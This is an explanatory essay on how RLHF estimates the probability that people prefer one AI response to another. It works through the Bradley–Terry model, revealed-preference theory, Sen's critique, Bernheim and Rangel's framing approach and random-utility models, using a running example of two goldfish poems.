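# What It Means for a Person to Prefer One AI Response to Another, and How the Answer Affects Estimates of P(a preferred to b | prompt)

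## The probability that one response is preferred, and how it is estimated

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains language models on people's comparisons between pairs of responses. A person reads a prompt and two responses and records which response is better. Developers use many such records to estimate how likely people are to prefer one response to another, then adjust the model to produce more of the responses people would probably prefer. Researchers write the probability that a person prefers response a to response b, given prompt x, as P(a ≻ b | x).

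*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) defines the probability that a is preferred to b as the probability that an individual chosen uniformly at random from society prefers a to b. This definition specifies how to combine people's preferences, but not what it means for one person to prefer a. It could mean that she picks a, or that she would pick a if she had read both responses properly, and the two can differ.

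### From a label to a trained model

In *The Nature of Preferences*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, Lambert gives an example in which facts cannot decide which response is better. In February 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish. One poem (a) is in rhyming couplets and describes the fish chasing sunlight and dreams. The other (b) rhymes only every second line and plays on the belief that goldfish forget everything after three seconds. Lambert contrasts the choice between them with the question of who is president of the United States, which has a right answer.

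An annotator, who may be a paid worker or an ordinary user, sees the prompt and both poems and gives a label. The interface determines how much detail the label can record. In *Preference Data*, Lambert describes an early Anthropic interface with an eight-point scale from strong preference for one response to strong preference for the other. The scale has no midpoint, so an annotator who finds the poems equally good must still choose one. An early version of Arena, a public site for comparing models, allowed ties. For training, Anthropic's researchers reduced the eight points to a binary signal, as other teams have done, so someone who barely prefers a and someone who strongly prefers it end up with the same label.

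Developers use these labels to train a reward model. This is usually a pretrained language model whose final layer they have replaced with one that outputs a single number, the score r(x, a) for response a to prompt x. The Bradley–Terry model links the scores to the probability:

P(a ≻ b | x) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, a) − r(x, b)))

Training adjusts the scores to make the labels as probable as possible under this formula. Suppose twenty annotators compare the goldfish poems, and fourteen choose a while six choose b. If the two scores are equal, the formula gives 0.50. Widening the gap in favour of a makes the fourteen labels more probable and the six less so. All twenty labels together are most probable at a gap of about 0.85, where the formula gives 0.70.

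The last stage changes the language model itself. Developers have usually fine-tuned it on responses written by people before any of the earlier stages. Now it generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the fine-tuned model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give a closed-form solution in which each response's starting probability is multiplied by e^(r/τ), where τ sets the strength of the penalty, and the results are rescaled to sum to one. If the model at first writes only the two goldfish poems, and equally often, a reward gap of 0.85 leads it to write poem a 70% of the time with τ = 1 and more than 99.9% of the time with τ = 0.1. A seven-to-three split among annotators can therefore become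 near-certainty in the model, depending on τ, which the annotators do not choose.

Some developers skip the separate reward model. Direct preference optimization, the best-known method of this kind, trains the language model directly on the labels. Liu and colleagues point out that it still relies on a single score for each response and on the same Bradley–Terry link.

### What the Bradley–Terry formula assumes

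Anyone who uses the formula assumes that each response to a prompt has one score, and that the probability depends only on the difference between the two scores. If the scores are equal, each response has a 50% chance of being preferred. Adding 100 to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a score has no meaning on its own.

This is a strong assumption, because it lets a developer derive comparisons that nobody made. If people prefer a to b with probability 0.70, and b to a third poem c with probability 0.70, the formula gives a probability of 0.84 that they prefer a to c. The assumption also rules out cycles. Maura-Rivero and colleagues give the standard example, with three people and three colours. Ana ranks red above blue above green, Bob ranks green above red above blue, and Carla ranks blue above green above red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two blue to green, and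 two green to red. No set of scores can reproduce those majorities. The closest fit gives all three colours the same score and so predicts an even split for every pair, although every pair splits two to one.

The score also doesn't depend on who provides the label, so the probability is the same for every annotator. Liu and colleagues call this homogeneous feedback. They note that annotators in practice differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring these differences can bias the estimated scores.

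### Why developers have to pool comparisons

Most pairs get far fewer than the twenty labels collected for this pair of poems, but even twenty give an imprecise estimate. With fourteen of the twenty choosing a, the estimate is 0.70 and its 95% interval runs from about 0.48 to 0.85. The data are compatible with both an even split and a majority of more than four to one. With a single label, for a, the interval runs from 0.21 to 1.00, so a developer learns almost nothing from it. A developer would need about 320 people to label this pair alone to reduce the margin to five percentage points either way.

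Developers don't buy that many labels for one pair. Lambert puts the price of a smaller contract for preference data at about $500,000, with the data delivered over about six weeks. A language model can also write an almost unlimited number of goldfish poems, so these two may never appear together again. Developers therefore spread their money over many prompts, and most pairs get only one label or a few. The reward model makes up for the missing labels by pooling those from many pairs to estimate each probability.

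The reward model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers that represent features of the text (4,096 numbers in the seven-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA). In the simplest version, the score is a weighted sum of those numbers, and the weights are fitted by ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the numbers for winning and losing responses. If annotators have tended to choose rhymed verse over looser verse in other comparisons, the weights on features that correlate with rhyme go up, and poem a gets a higher score than poem b even if no one has compared the two.

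So the estimate for the goldfish pair comes mostly from other people's labels on other texts. Pooling these labels makes the estimate more precise, but it also lets in anything that regularly sways labels. Lambert lists length, formatting, flattery of the user's opinions and the opening words of a response among the known influences. Collecting more labels of the same kind makes the estimate of their combined effect more exact but does not remove them.

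### What the probability ranges over

Suppose there were no sampling error and the probability that poem a is preferred to poem b were exactly 0.70. Thirty of every hundred labels would still go to b, so something must vary from one label to the next, and there are at least four candidates.

A probability of 0.70 may arise because people differ from one another. For example, 70 people in a hundred might like couplets and always pick a, while the other 30 find them trite and always pick b. The probability of picking a is then 0.70 across the group, but either 1 or 0 for each person.

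Alternatively, the annotators may all agree, but the prompt leaves out a relevant fact, such as whether the poem is for a child's birthday card or a magazine of light verse. Every annotator thinks that a suits the card and b suits the magazine, and seven in ten happen to imagine the card. Here the context varies, meaning the facts about the user, the purpose or the setting that bear on which response is better.

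The variation can also lie within each person. The poems are closely matched, and anyone who compares them picks a about seven times in ten, depending on their mood or the poem they read just before. Lambert raises a similar concern that preferences may shift as an annotator works through many examples in a row, while the usual analysis treats the labels as independent.

The remaining candidate is the way the responses are presented. Suppose that forty people in a hundred prefer a regardless of its position, and the other sixty have no preference and choose whichever poem they read first. If the interface puts each poem first half the time, a gets forty labels plus half of sixty, which is seventy. Maura-Rivero and colleagues allow for a similar case by distinguishing the probability that a person selects a from the probability that she prefers it. If indifferent people choose at random, the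 selection probability equals the share who prefer a plus half the share who are indifferent. Randomising the order keeps position from favouring either poem overall, but thirty of the seventy labels for a still come from people with no preference.

When each annotator answers once, in whatever context comes to mind and with the responses in random order, all four populations produce statistically identical data, with independent labels of which 70% favour a. Adding more annotators would therefore not help tell the populations apart. A researcher would have to collect different data, for instance by asking the same person again, stating the purpose in the prompt, or showing the same annotator both orders.

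What a developer should do next depends on why the figure is 0.70. If it reflects lasting differences in taste, some users would be better served by b, and a model with information about their taste could give them b. If it reflects an unstated purpose, asking users about their purpose would help everyone. If it comes from people with no view, the figure overstates how many would mind getting b.

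A common way to model differences between annotators assumes that they all share one ranking and treats disagreement as error. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the method gives each annotator a reliability parameter β that multiplies the score gap. At the gap of 0.85, an annotator picks a with probability 0.56 if β = 0.3, 0.70 if β = 1, and 0.93 if β = 3. As long as β is positive, every annotator in this model favours a, so the thirty people who find couplets trite count as poor judges of a ranking that they in fact reject. Other methods fit separate scores for individuals or subgroups. Liu and colleagues regard choosing what to estimate (an average, a subgroup's utility, a personal one or some robust aggregate) as the central challenge for statistics, ahead of fitting a richer model.

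### Human comparisons in 2026

Comparisons by people are no longer the only source of reward, and for some tasks developers do not need them. *A Cheap Verifier Is Good Enough* (2026) describes two alternatives. Verifiable rewards, common in mathematics and coding, come from a program that checks the answer against a known solution. Rubrics break quality into explicit criteria, which a language model scores one by one. According to *JudgmentBench* (2026), preferences and rubrics are the two dominant forms of supervision in domains where a program cannot check the answer. Goldfish poems fall into this category, and a rubric for them would still need someone to decide how much rhyme should count.

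The laboratories' own documents show that they still use human comparisons. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) lists "preference selection" among the tasks for which the company engages crowd workers. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) names human preference signals alongside task-specific feedback in its reinforcement learning, and describes separate specialist models for science and mathematics, for coding with tools, and for helpfulness and safety. Old labels can also shape new models. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, used no newly collected annotations and took the rewards for its RLHF stage from an existing open reward model, so the new model inherited whatever notion of preference went into that reward model. Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is unknown.

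### Two open questions

Maura-Rivero and colleagues mainly argue for a different way of combining preferences, a voting rule called the maximal lottery. In their experiments, they stipulate what an individual preference means. They invent a population with fixed rankings of three colours, draw a pair of colours and a person at random, and label the pair according to that person's ranking. They repeat this 2,048 times, always with the same prompt.

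Real annotators don't come with a known ranking of responses, and the paper's limitations section raises two questions about estimating P(a ≻ b | x). The first is what it means to say that an individual prefers a to b, including whether it is realistic to infer this from choices between pairs of sentences and whether better methods exist. The paper cites Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) for discussion, and suggests microeconomics and the economics of industrial organization as fields with long practice in similar problems. The second question is how to capture the way preferences depend on context as well as on the prompt, since an answer that works in a comedy show may be out of place in a professional setting. On this question, the paper cites *A Theory of Appropriateness with Applications to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) by Leibo and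 colleagues.

The questions are harder to keep apart than the numbering suggests, since an account of what a preference is usually implies something about which contexts belong in it. Five accounts are worth taking seriously:

- To prefer a is to choose it over b when both are available, and the label records that choice.
- A person has a fairly stable value for each response, and the label reports which value is higher, with some error.
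- People often have no ranking of the two responses until someone asks, and they form one on the spot from whatever comes to mind.
- What a person prefers is what she would favour after adequate information and reflection, whatever she picks at first sight.
- A preference follows from a person's reasons together with the role and setting she is in, so that there may be no ranking of a and b apart from these.

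## Preference as choice

Suppose an annotator reads the two goldfish poems and clicks on poem a. On the simplest account, to prefer a to b is to choose a when both are available, so her click is enough to establish that she prefers a. Economists call this revealed preference. Paul Samuelson introduced the theory in 1938 as a way to study what consumers buy without assuming anything about the satisfaction they get from it.

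A consumer who buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another reveals a preference for the basket she bought. Samuelson required only that her choices be consistent, meaning that if she chooses x when y is available, she must not choose y on another occasion when x is available. This condition is now called the weak axiom of revealed preference. If her choices also contain no longer cycles, such as choosing x over y, y over z, and z over x, an economist can rank the options and assign numbers to the ranking without claiming that she has those numbers in her head.

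### The case for leaving minds out

Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Case for Mindless Economics*, defended this approach against colleagues who wanted to test economic theories with brain scans and psychological findings. They argued that economic models exist to explain choices, so only evidence about choices can confirm or refute them. If two models predict different choices, choices are enough to decide between them. In standard economics, they wrote, "utility maximization" and "choice" are synonymous. Hausman (2012) quotes this line to dispute it. Their position is less extreme than the title suggests, because they don't rule out a use for psychology and neuroscience in economics, as the economics blog Noahpinion points out in *"The Case For Mindless Economics", 10 years on* (2015).

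The approach suits a developer, who can record an annotator's clicks but can't observe her mind. It also gives the reward model's scores a modest, defensible meaning. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) describes utility as a construct that helps economists organise what they know about behaviour and predict choices they haven't observed. A reward model does the same for labels. A score gap of 0.85 between the poems is shorthand for the prediction that 70% of people will choose a, and it needn't measure anything in their minds.

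Bernheim and Rangel point out that revealed preference can mean treating a choice as evidence of the person's underlying aims, or treating the choice itself as the preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes a problem with the first approach, drawing on earlier work by Armstrong and Mindermann. The same behaviour fits a person who pursues her aims and a person with the opposite aims who always acts against them. We can't tell the two apart from behaviour alone, even if we favour simpler explanations. The problem doesn't arise if preferring a to b just consists in choosing a.

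There is also a moral argument. Bernheim and Rangel suggest that choices may deserve respect because they are choices, whatever caused them. A developer who follows the labels on these grounds doesn't have to claim to know better than the people who gave them.

Kőszegi and Rabin (2008) argue that choices alone can never show which situations make people better off. Even with unlimited data and perfectly rational choosers, some further assumption is necessary. So a developer who defines preference as choice can report that most people pick poem a, but can't conclude from this alone that poem a is better for them. Critics also object that revealed preference theory gives no causal explanation of why people choose as they do. *Unificationist defence of revealed preferences* (2019) accepts this but replies that a theory can explain by unifying what it covers. Prediction is enough for fitting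 a reward model, but a developer who wants to know why thirty people in a hundred chose poem b needs more.

### How training adopts the definition

Each record in a preference dataset consists of a prompt x, the response the annotator picked (y⁺) and the response she passed over (y⁻). To make the labels as probable as possible, as Maura-Rivero and colleagues set it out, training minimises the average over all records of

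−log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))

where σ is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. If the score gap in favour of poem a is 0.85, each label for a adds 0.36 to the total and each label for b adds 1.20. Researchers usually call y⁺ the preferred response, but it owes that title entirely to the click. An annotator who spent ten minutes on the poems counts exactly as much as one who clicked without reading them, and only other labels can offset a careless one.

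Zhi-Xuan and colleagues trace this practice to revealed preference theory and write that AI researchers often take its assumptions for granted. The version these researchers use is looser than Samuelson's, because it only requires people to choose the higher-scoring response more often than the other, not every time.

Annotators also differ from shoppers, who get the apple they pick, and this weakens the analogy. An annotator earns the same whichever poem she picks, and other people will read the poems the model goes on to write. Economists can test whether a shopper is indifferent between two apples by offering her a penny to take the other one. This test would fail with an annotator, because she loses nothing by taking the penny even if she has a firm opinion about the poems. Strictly speaking, she is choosing between two buttons under instructions to pick the better response. A user who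 compares two answers to her own question is closer to the shopper, because she may go on to use the answer she picks.

### Selecting and preferring

Write P̃(a ≻ b) for the probability that a person selects a, and P(a ~ b) for the probability that she is indifferent. The rule that Maura-Rivero and colleagues give for people who break ties at random is then

P̃(a ≻ b) = P(a ≻ b) + ½P(a ~ b)

Suppose that 40 people in a hundred prefer a, 20 prefer b and 40 are indifferent. If the indifferent people split evenly, a is selected with probability 0.60, and its lead over b is still 20. Because the lead doesn't change, Maura-Rivero and colleagues can prove that their voting rule, the maximal lottery, gives the same result with selections as with preferences. This doesn't hold for a reward model, which is fitted to the probability and not the lead. The score gap between a and b would be 0.41 if the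 model were fitted to all hundred people's selections, but 0.69 if it were fitted only to those of the 60 who have a preference.

The formula fails if indifferent people break ties by some feature of the response, such as its length. Suppose that 80% of the indifferent people in this example pick the longer poem. If a is longer, its selection probability rises to 0.72. If b is longer, a's selection probability falls to 0.48, so b gets a majority of the labels even though twice as many people prefer a as prefer b. Shuffling the order evens out a habit of clicking on the first poem, but it doesn't correct for length, because these people pick the longer poem in either position.

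The formula also assumes that everyone who has a preference selects accordingly. Suppose that in another group, 60 people prefer a and 40 prefer b, but 30 of the 60 prefer a so slightly that they click on whichever poem comes first. If the order is shuffled, a gets 30 labels from the people who firmly prefer it and about 15 from those who click on the first poem. Only about 45 of the 100 labels then favor a, even though 60 people prefer it and nobody is indifferent.

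If preference is simply choice, all these cases are hard to describe from single clicks, because an indifferent annotator who clicks on response a counts as preferring a. Economists account for indifference by allowing that a person may be willing to choose either of two options, but one click can show only one option she was willing to choose. Detecting indifference takes at least a second observation of the same person, and if her two choices differ, the researcher must still decide what to conclude.

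### Sen on menus, beliefs and consistency

Samuelson's theory assumes that choices can be consistent or inconsistent with one another. Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, called this idea "essentially confused". He argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

*External Norms and Rationality of Choice* (Bossert and Suzumura, 2008) quotes Amartya Sen's example of a dinner guest who is offered a fruit basket with one apple left. She can take the apple or nothing, and she politely takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one. So she chooses nothing over an apple when it is the only one, but chooses that same apple over nothing when there is another. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, but her behaviour is reasonable, since she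 likes apples and doesn't want to take the last one.

A menu can also change what the chooser believes. In another of Sen's examples, someone accepts a distant acquaintance's invitation to tea, but would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. He would not have taken the cocaine, but he would have learned from the offer that people use it in that house. Bossert and Suzumura show that his ranking of the possible outcomes can be the same under either menu. He prefers tea in a drug-free house to staying at home, and staying at home to tea in a house where people use cocaine.

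Annotators can be in the same position. Suppose that answer a confidently states a drug dose and answer b tells the user to check with a pharmacist. An annotator who doesn't know the right dose picks a. If she also sees a third answer that is too garbled to use but includes a note that the manufacturer has withdrawn that dose, she picks b. She wanted a safe and correct answer both times. Annotators usually see only two responses at once, so whether they notice an error in a may depend on which response it is paired with.

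Sen's argument applies to presentation order too. An annotator might see the goldfish poems in both orders and click on the first poem each time. Her clicks contradict each other as choices between poems but are consistent as choices between screen positions. A developer who calls her inconsistent is assuming that she was trying to judge the poems, which the developer can't confirm from the clicks alone. In most preference datasets the issue doesn't arise, because each annotator sees a pair only once and never sees the same two responses in a larger set, so she cannot violate the weak axiom however carelessly she clicks.

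*Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'* (Hédoin, 2016) examines one reply from defenders of revealed preference, that Sen's arguments don't damage the theory once everyone agrees that it allows for motives and other mental processes. This reply answers the charge that economists deny that minds exist, but we still can't make sense of the dinner guest's choices without considering her manners.

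Bossert and Suzumura add norms to the theory as a list of pairs, each consisting of a menu and an item that some norm forbids people to choose from it. A chosen item then only has to be at least as good as the other permitted items. Since the norm forbids taking the last apple, the guest who takes nothing does not reveal that she would rather have nothing than an apple, and her choices are consistent again. Similarly, if a developer's guidelines forbid annotators to pick any response that contains medical advice, a label for the other response is not evidence of which one the annotator would rather have received.

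The difficulty is that the norms have to come from somewhere other than the choices. Bossert and Suzumura place no limit on which norms an economist may assume, and a norm that forbade everything except what the person chose would make any behaviour consistent. They accept Sen's point that nobody can judge the rationality of choices from their internal structure alone. A developer at least knows what the guidelines are.

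Others would redescribe the options, so that "the last apple" and "one of two apples" count as different options. Bernheim and Rangel point out that if every feature of a situation becomes part of the option, no option ever appears in more than one situation, and past choices offer no guidance for new ones.

### Counting only choices that survive a change of frame

Bernheim and Rangel propose a repair that keeps choice as the definition but asks for more than one choice. They describe a choice situation as a set of options X together with an "ancillary condition" d. This is a frame: a feature of the presentation that may affect behaviour but that an outsider wouldn't count when judging the result. Order, labelling and the marking of one option as the default are typical frames. They then define a relation P\*:

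x P\* y if, in every situation (X, d) that counts and offers both x and y, the person does not choose y.

Response a ranks above response b only if the person never chooses b when a is available. If she sometimes chooses a and sometimes b, the two are unranked.

One suggested test of whether a feature belongs to the frame or to the option is whether it would remain if someone else chose on the person's behalf. A red car is still red when somebody else picks it for her, so colour belongs to the car. A trained model in effect chooses for the user when it answers, and she usually sees one response. If that response is a poem, it keeps its rhyme scheme but loses its place in the order, because there is no other poem on the screen, so order belongs to the frame.

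By this test, length and flattery are part of the response, not the frame. If annotators reliably choose longer answers, they prefer them, and a developer who corrects for length is using some other idea of preference. Bernheim and Rangel let analysts leave out situations that confuse or manipulate the chooser, which might cover flattery, but they would want an explicit justification.

One advantage of this relation is that it never overrules a choice. If a person chooses an option from a set in any frame that counts, no other option in that set ranks above it. Every other relation with this property ranks fewer pairs. Another advantage is that the relation can't contain a cycle. If someone ranked a above b, b above c and c above a, she couldn't choose any of them when offered all three, because each ranks below another available option. But she must choose something, so the cycle is impossible.

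This proof requires the person to choose from all three options at once. Bernheim and Rangel consider someone who chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a. If she then picks a from the full set, a and c become unranked, which breaks the cycle. The cycle remains if she only ever sees pairs, so developers who collect only pairwise labels cannot rely on the proof to rule out cycles.

### A worked example with two orders

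Suppose 100 people compare the goldfish poems twice, once with a first and once with b first. Forty-five choose a both times, 25 choose b both times, and 30 switch. By Bernheim and Rangel's rule, 45 rank a above b, 25 rank b above a, and 30 have no ranking.

P(a ≻ b | x) is a single number, so anyone estimating it must decide how to count the 30. The probability is 0.45 if all of them belong with b and 0.75 if they all belong with a. The choices alone narrow it only to that range.

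| Treatment of the 30 switchers | P(a ≻ b) | Score gap in the Bradley–Terry model |
|---|---|---|
| All counted for b | 0.45 | −0.20 |
| Half counted for each poem | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Left out | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| All counted for a | 0.75 | 1.10 |

The range includes 0.50, so these choices don't establish that most people prefer a. In standard practice, each person would have compared the poems once, in random order. About 60 of the 100 labels would have favoured a, and the developer would have recorded 0.60 with no sign that anyone might switch. That figure is a good forecast of the next label. The figure of 0.64 (45 out of 70) describes only people whose choice doesn't depend on the order, so it leaves out almost a third of the group.

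Comparing the two orders across different groups of people wouldn't reveal the number of switchers either. If 20 of the 30 switchers always click on the first poem and 10 always click on the second, a gets 65% of the labels when it comes first and 55% when it comes second. The two habits partly cancel out, so the ten-point difference suggests that about 10 people in 100 respond to order, when the true number is 30.

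In this example, the estimate of 0.60 implies that if a model were trained to write only poem a, 40 people in a hundred would rather have had b. On Bernheim and Rangel's account, the number is only 25, because the 30 switchers choose a in one of the two orders and giving them a doesn't go against their choices.

### What the repair costs

Showing each pair in more than one frame costs more money. A budget of 100,000 labels covers 100,000 pairs if one annotator sees each pair once, but only 50,000 if the annotator sees each pair in both orders. Each additional frame reduces the number of pairs further.

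Adding frames can remove rankings but never create them. Suppose the developer rewords the instructions and repeats the comparison. Of the 45 firm supporters of a, 10 now choose b at least once, and of the 25 firm supporters of b, 5 now choose a at least once. That leaves 35 people who rank a higher, 20 who rank b higher and 45 with no ranking, so the range widens from 0.45–0.75 to 0.35–0.80. With enough frames, few rankings might remain. Bernheim and Rangel acknowledge that if every conceivable situation counted, choices might be too inconsistent to serve as a guide, and that analysts would have to leave some situations out.

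The choices alone can't determine which situations to leave out. Bernheim and Rangel give the example of someone who chooses x over y when the moment comes but chose y over x the day before. One observer may trust the earlier choice because she made it before temptation set in, while another may trust the later one because she could then appreciate what she was getting. Bernheim and Rangel write that choice patterns alone cannot settle the disagreement. Sen's objection therefore still applies, since a developer needs some idea of what annotators are trying to do before deciding which of their choices count. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, a later paper on the economics of inconsistent choice, lists rival methods that classify certain choices as mistakes or use people's reports of their own well-being, but these methods also need a justification beyond the choices themselves.

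Reward models have a further difficulty with unranked pairs, because the Bradley–Terry model cannot represent them. The nearest substitute is a tie, but if a person's scores for two poems were exactly equal, correcting a misprint in one would make the person prefer it. By contrast, someone who always clicks on whichever poem appears first may keep doing so after the correction. Similarly, in Bernheim and Rangel's example, where exposure to an arbitrary number sways a consumer's spending, two baskets of goods can remain unranked even after one gains slightly more of everything.

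The relation also treats all switchers alike. One may have a mild but lasting preference for poem a that the order can override, while another may have no view of the poems at all. Bernheim and Rangel's framework applies regardless of what process produces the choices, so it leaves the poems unranked for both people.

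## Preference as a stable value observed with error

Bernheim and Rangel's rule leaves the goldfish poems unranked for anyone who switches when the order changes. On the view behind most reward models, which economists call random utility, such a person may still prefer poem a. She places a lasting value on each poem and picks the one she values more, but random noise sometimes tips her answer the other way. One label is therefore only weak evidence of what she prefers, but the evidence becomes strong with many labels.

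### Thurstone, Luce and McFadden

The mathematics goes back to *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927) by the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who wanted to measure qualities such as the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings. An observer who compares the same two specimens on different occasions doesn't always give the same answer, so Thurstone concluded that the impression each specimen makes fluctuates. A specimen's most common impression determines its place on the scale, and impressions of an ambiguous specimen vary more. The observer picks whichever specimen makes the better impression at that moment. Thurstone let readers think of the underlying process as psychical, neural, chemical or electrical.

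Thurstone's law first applied to one observer who repeats every comparison many times. To extend it to a group in which each person judges each pair once, he also had to assume that impressions across the group follow a normal distribution. He thought this assumption was safe unless prejudices for or against some element of the specimen split the group, as would happen if some people loved rhyming couplets and others found them trite. His later paper *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences* applied the simplest version of the law to a group of observers who each judged once, although prejudices could plausibly split a group on that subject. Most preference datasets for language models also rely on single judgments from a group of people.

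In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry gave each item a positive number. In their model, the probability that one item beats another is its number divided by the sum of the two. If the numbers for poems a and b are 7 and 3, a wins with probability 0.70. Reward models use the logarithms of these numbers as scores. In 1959 the psychologist Duncan Luce extended the same ratio to choices among any number of options.

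Daniel McFadden brought these ideas into economics. He recalls in Access Magazine that he drew on Thurstone, Luce and the economist Jacob Marschak to devise the multinomial logit model, which predicts choices between distinct alternatives from attributes such as their cost. The model's probabilities come from a distribution of tastes. Each person may know exactly what she wants, and her choice looks random only to an economist who doesn't know her tastes. The formula barely changed between 1927 and McFadden's work, but the random term had come to describe differences between people as well as fluctuations within one person.

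### Deriving the formula

Let v_a and v_b be a person's values for the two poems, and let ε_a and ε_b be the noise on one occasion. She picks a if

v_a + ε_a > v_b + ε_b

Write Δ for the value gap v_a − v_b. She then picks a whenever ε_b is less than Δ + ε_a.

Suppose that the two noise terms are independent and each follows a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a longer tail on the right. The probability that a Gumbel variable is below t is exp(−e^(−t)). If ε_a happens to equal t, the probability that ε_b is low enough for a to win is therefore

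exp(−e^(−(Δ + t))) = exp(−e^(−Δ) · e^(−t))

To get the overall probability, we average this over all values of t, weighting each by the Gumbel density e^(−t) · exp(−e^(−t)):

P(a ≻ b) = ∫ e^(−t) · exp(−(1 + e^(−Δ)) · e^(−t)) dt

Substituting z = e^(−t) turns this into the integral of exp(−(1 + e^(−Δ)) · z) from zero to infinity, which is

P(a ≻ b) = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula. At a value gap of 0.85, e^(−0.85) is 0.427, and 1/1.427 gives 0.70.

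Thurstone used Gaussian noise. In his simplest version (Case V), the noise terms are independent and have the same standard deviation, which serves as the unit of the scale. The difference between them then has a standard deviation of √2, so

P(a ≻ b) = Φ(Δ / √2)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A probability of 0.70 now corresponds to a gap of 0.74, because the unit is different. If we match the two formulas at 0.70 and then widen the gap, they stay close together for some distance.

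| Value gap | Gumbel noise | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| The gap that gives 0.70 | 0.700 | 0.700 |
| Twice that gap | 0.845 | 0.853 |
| Three times | 0.927 | 0.942 |
| Five times | 0.986 | 0.996 |

The difference matters mainly for pairs in which one response is much better. At five times the gap, the worse response wins about 14 times in a thousand with Gumbel noise and about 4 times with Gaussian noise. One careless click on the much worse response therefore changes the estimated scores more if the developer assumes Gaussian noise.

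Under either formula, a score gap measures the value gap only relative to the noise. If the value gap and the noise both double, the probability stays at 0.70. A score gap of 0.85 could mean that a careful annotator slightly prefers a, or that a careless one strongly prefers it.

### What a single scale commits us to

If each response has one value, the values can't form a cycle. When a beats b more than half the time and b beats c more than half the time, a must also beat c more than half the time. If the noise is equal and independent for every response, a must beat c at least as often as a beats b and at least as often as b beats c.

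Luce's ratio rule also requires that adding a third option not change the ratio between the probabilities of choosing the first two. Transport economists test this requirement with an example. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus the other half. The company then adds a blue bus on the same route. Under Luce's rule, driving and the red bus must remain equally likely. The two buses must also be equally likely, because the commuter doesn't care about colour, so her probability of driving falls from a half to a third. A real commuter would still drive half the time and divide her other trips between the buses.

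The same thing happens with near-identical responses. Suppose people choose poem a, which is written in couplets, over poem b by seven to three. A developer then adds a third response, a′, which is poem a with one comma moved. Under Luce's condition the three probabilities are in the ratio 7 : 7 : 3, so the share for b drops from 0.30 to 0.18, although it should barely change. The error comes from assuming independent noise. Someone in the mood for couplets will value both copies more, but the formula draws separate noise for each copy, so couplets get two independent chances at the highest value.

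Annotators usually see only two responses, so a developer won't observe this three-way choice. But near-copies also cause wrong predictions when responses are compared in pairs. Suppose that a contains a misprint, a′ corrects it, and 95% of people pick a′ over a. In the Bradley–Terry model, this corresponds to a score gap of 2.94. Adding the gap of 0.85 between a and b gives a predicted 98% chance that a′ beats b. Yet people who dislike couplets are unlikely to change their minds over a misprint, so the true figure is probably only a little above 70%.

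### Mistakes and changes of mind

Suppose an annotator compares the goldfish poems on many occasions and picks a 70% of the time. She may always prefer a and choose b by mistake the other 30% of the time, through haste or a misclick. Or she may prefer b on those occasions because her mood has changed. The formula is the same in both cases, but a model that always writes poem a would give her the poem she prefers every time in the first case and only 70% of the time in the second.

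Which reading is more plausible depends on the prompt. The running example in the survey by Liu and colleagues asks who the South African president is. One model names Jacob Zuma, and GPT-4 names Cyril Ramaphosa, the preferred answer. An annotator who picked Zuma would almost certainly have made a mistake. When someone picks the goldfish poem she usually likes less, it is harder to say what would make her choice a mistake.

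The distinction also affects what counts as evidence of irrational preferences. In *Intransitivity of Preferences*, Tversky (1969) tried to produce cycles in the choices of individual people. He used five gambles, a to e, in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. The cards showed the prize as a number but the chance only as the black part of a disc, so small differences in probability were hard to see. Tversky expected some people to ignore these small differences and take the larger prize when two gambles were neighbours in the series, but to go by probability when the gambles were far apart. Someone following that rule would choose a over b, b over c, c over d and d over e, but e over a.

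Tversky invited 18 Harvard undergraduates to a preliminary session and kept the eight who showed signs of this pattern. Over five weekly sessions, each student chose between every pair of gambles 20 times, with other gambles mixed in so they wouldn't remember their answers. Tversky defined a person as preferring x to y if she chose x more than half the time. By this definition, six of the eight had cycles in their preferences, and his statistical test rejected transitivity for five of them. The first participant chose a over c in 14 of 20 trials and c over e in 12, but e over a in 17.

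In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with percentile scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social facility. This task is closer to judging responses on several qualities at once. Of 36 students, 15 passed the screening. About 31% of their triples of choices were intransitive, compared with the 20% that Tversky expected from noise alone. When shown that his choices formed cycles, one student said he must have made a mistake somewhere. After Tversky explained the rule that produces such cycles, the student called it a reasonable way to choose.

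### The same choices without cycles

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) disputes inferring a person's preferences from the options she chooses most often. In its example, a student meets his adviser three times a week and each time offers her a choice between two of three meeting places. She picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. By Tversky's definition her preferences are cyclical. But she teaches in a different building each day and always picks the nearer place, so her ranking is transitive each time but changes with the building.

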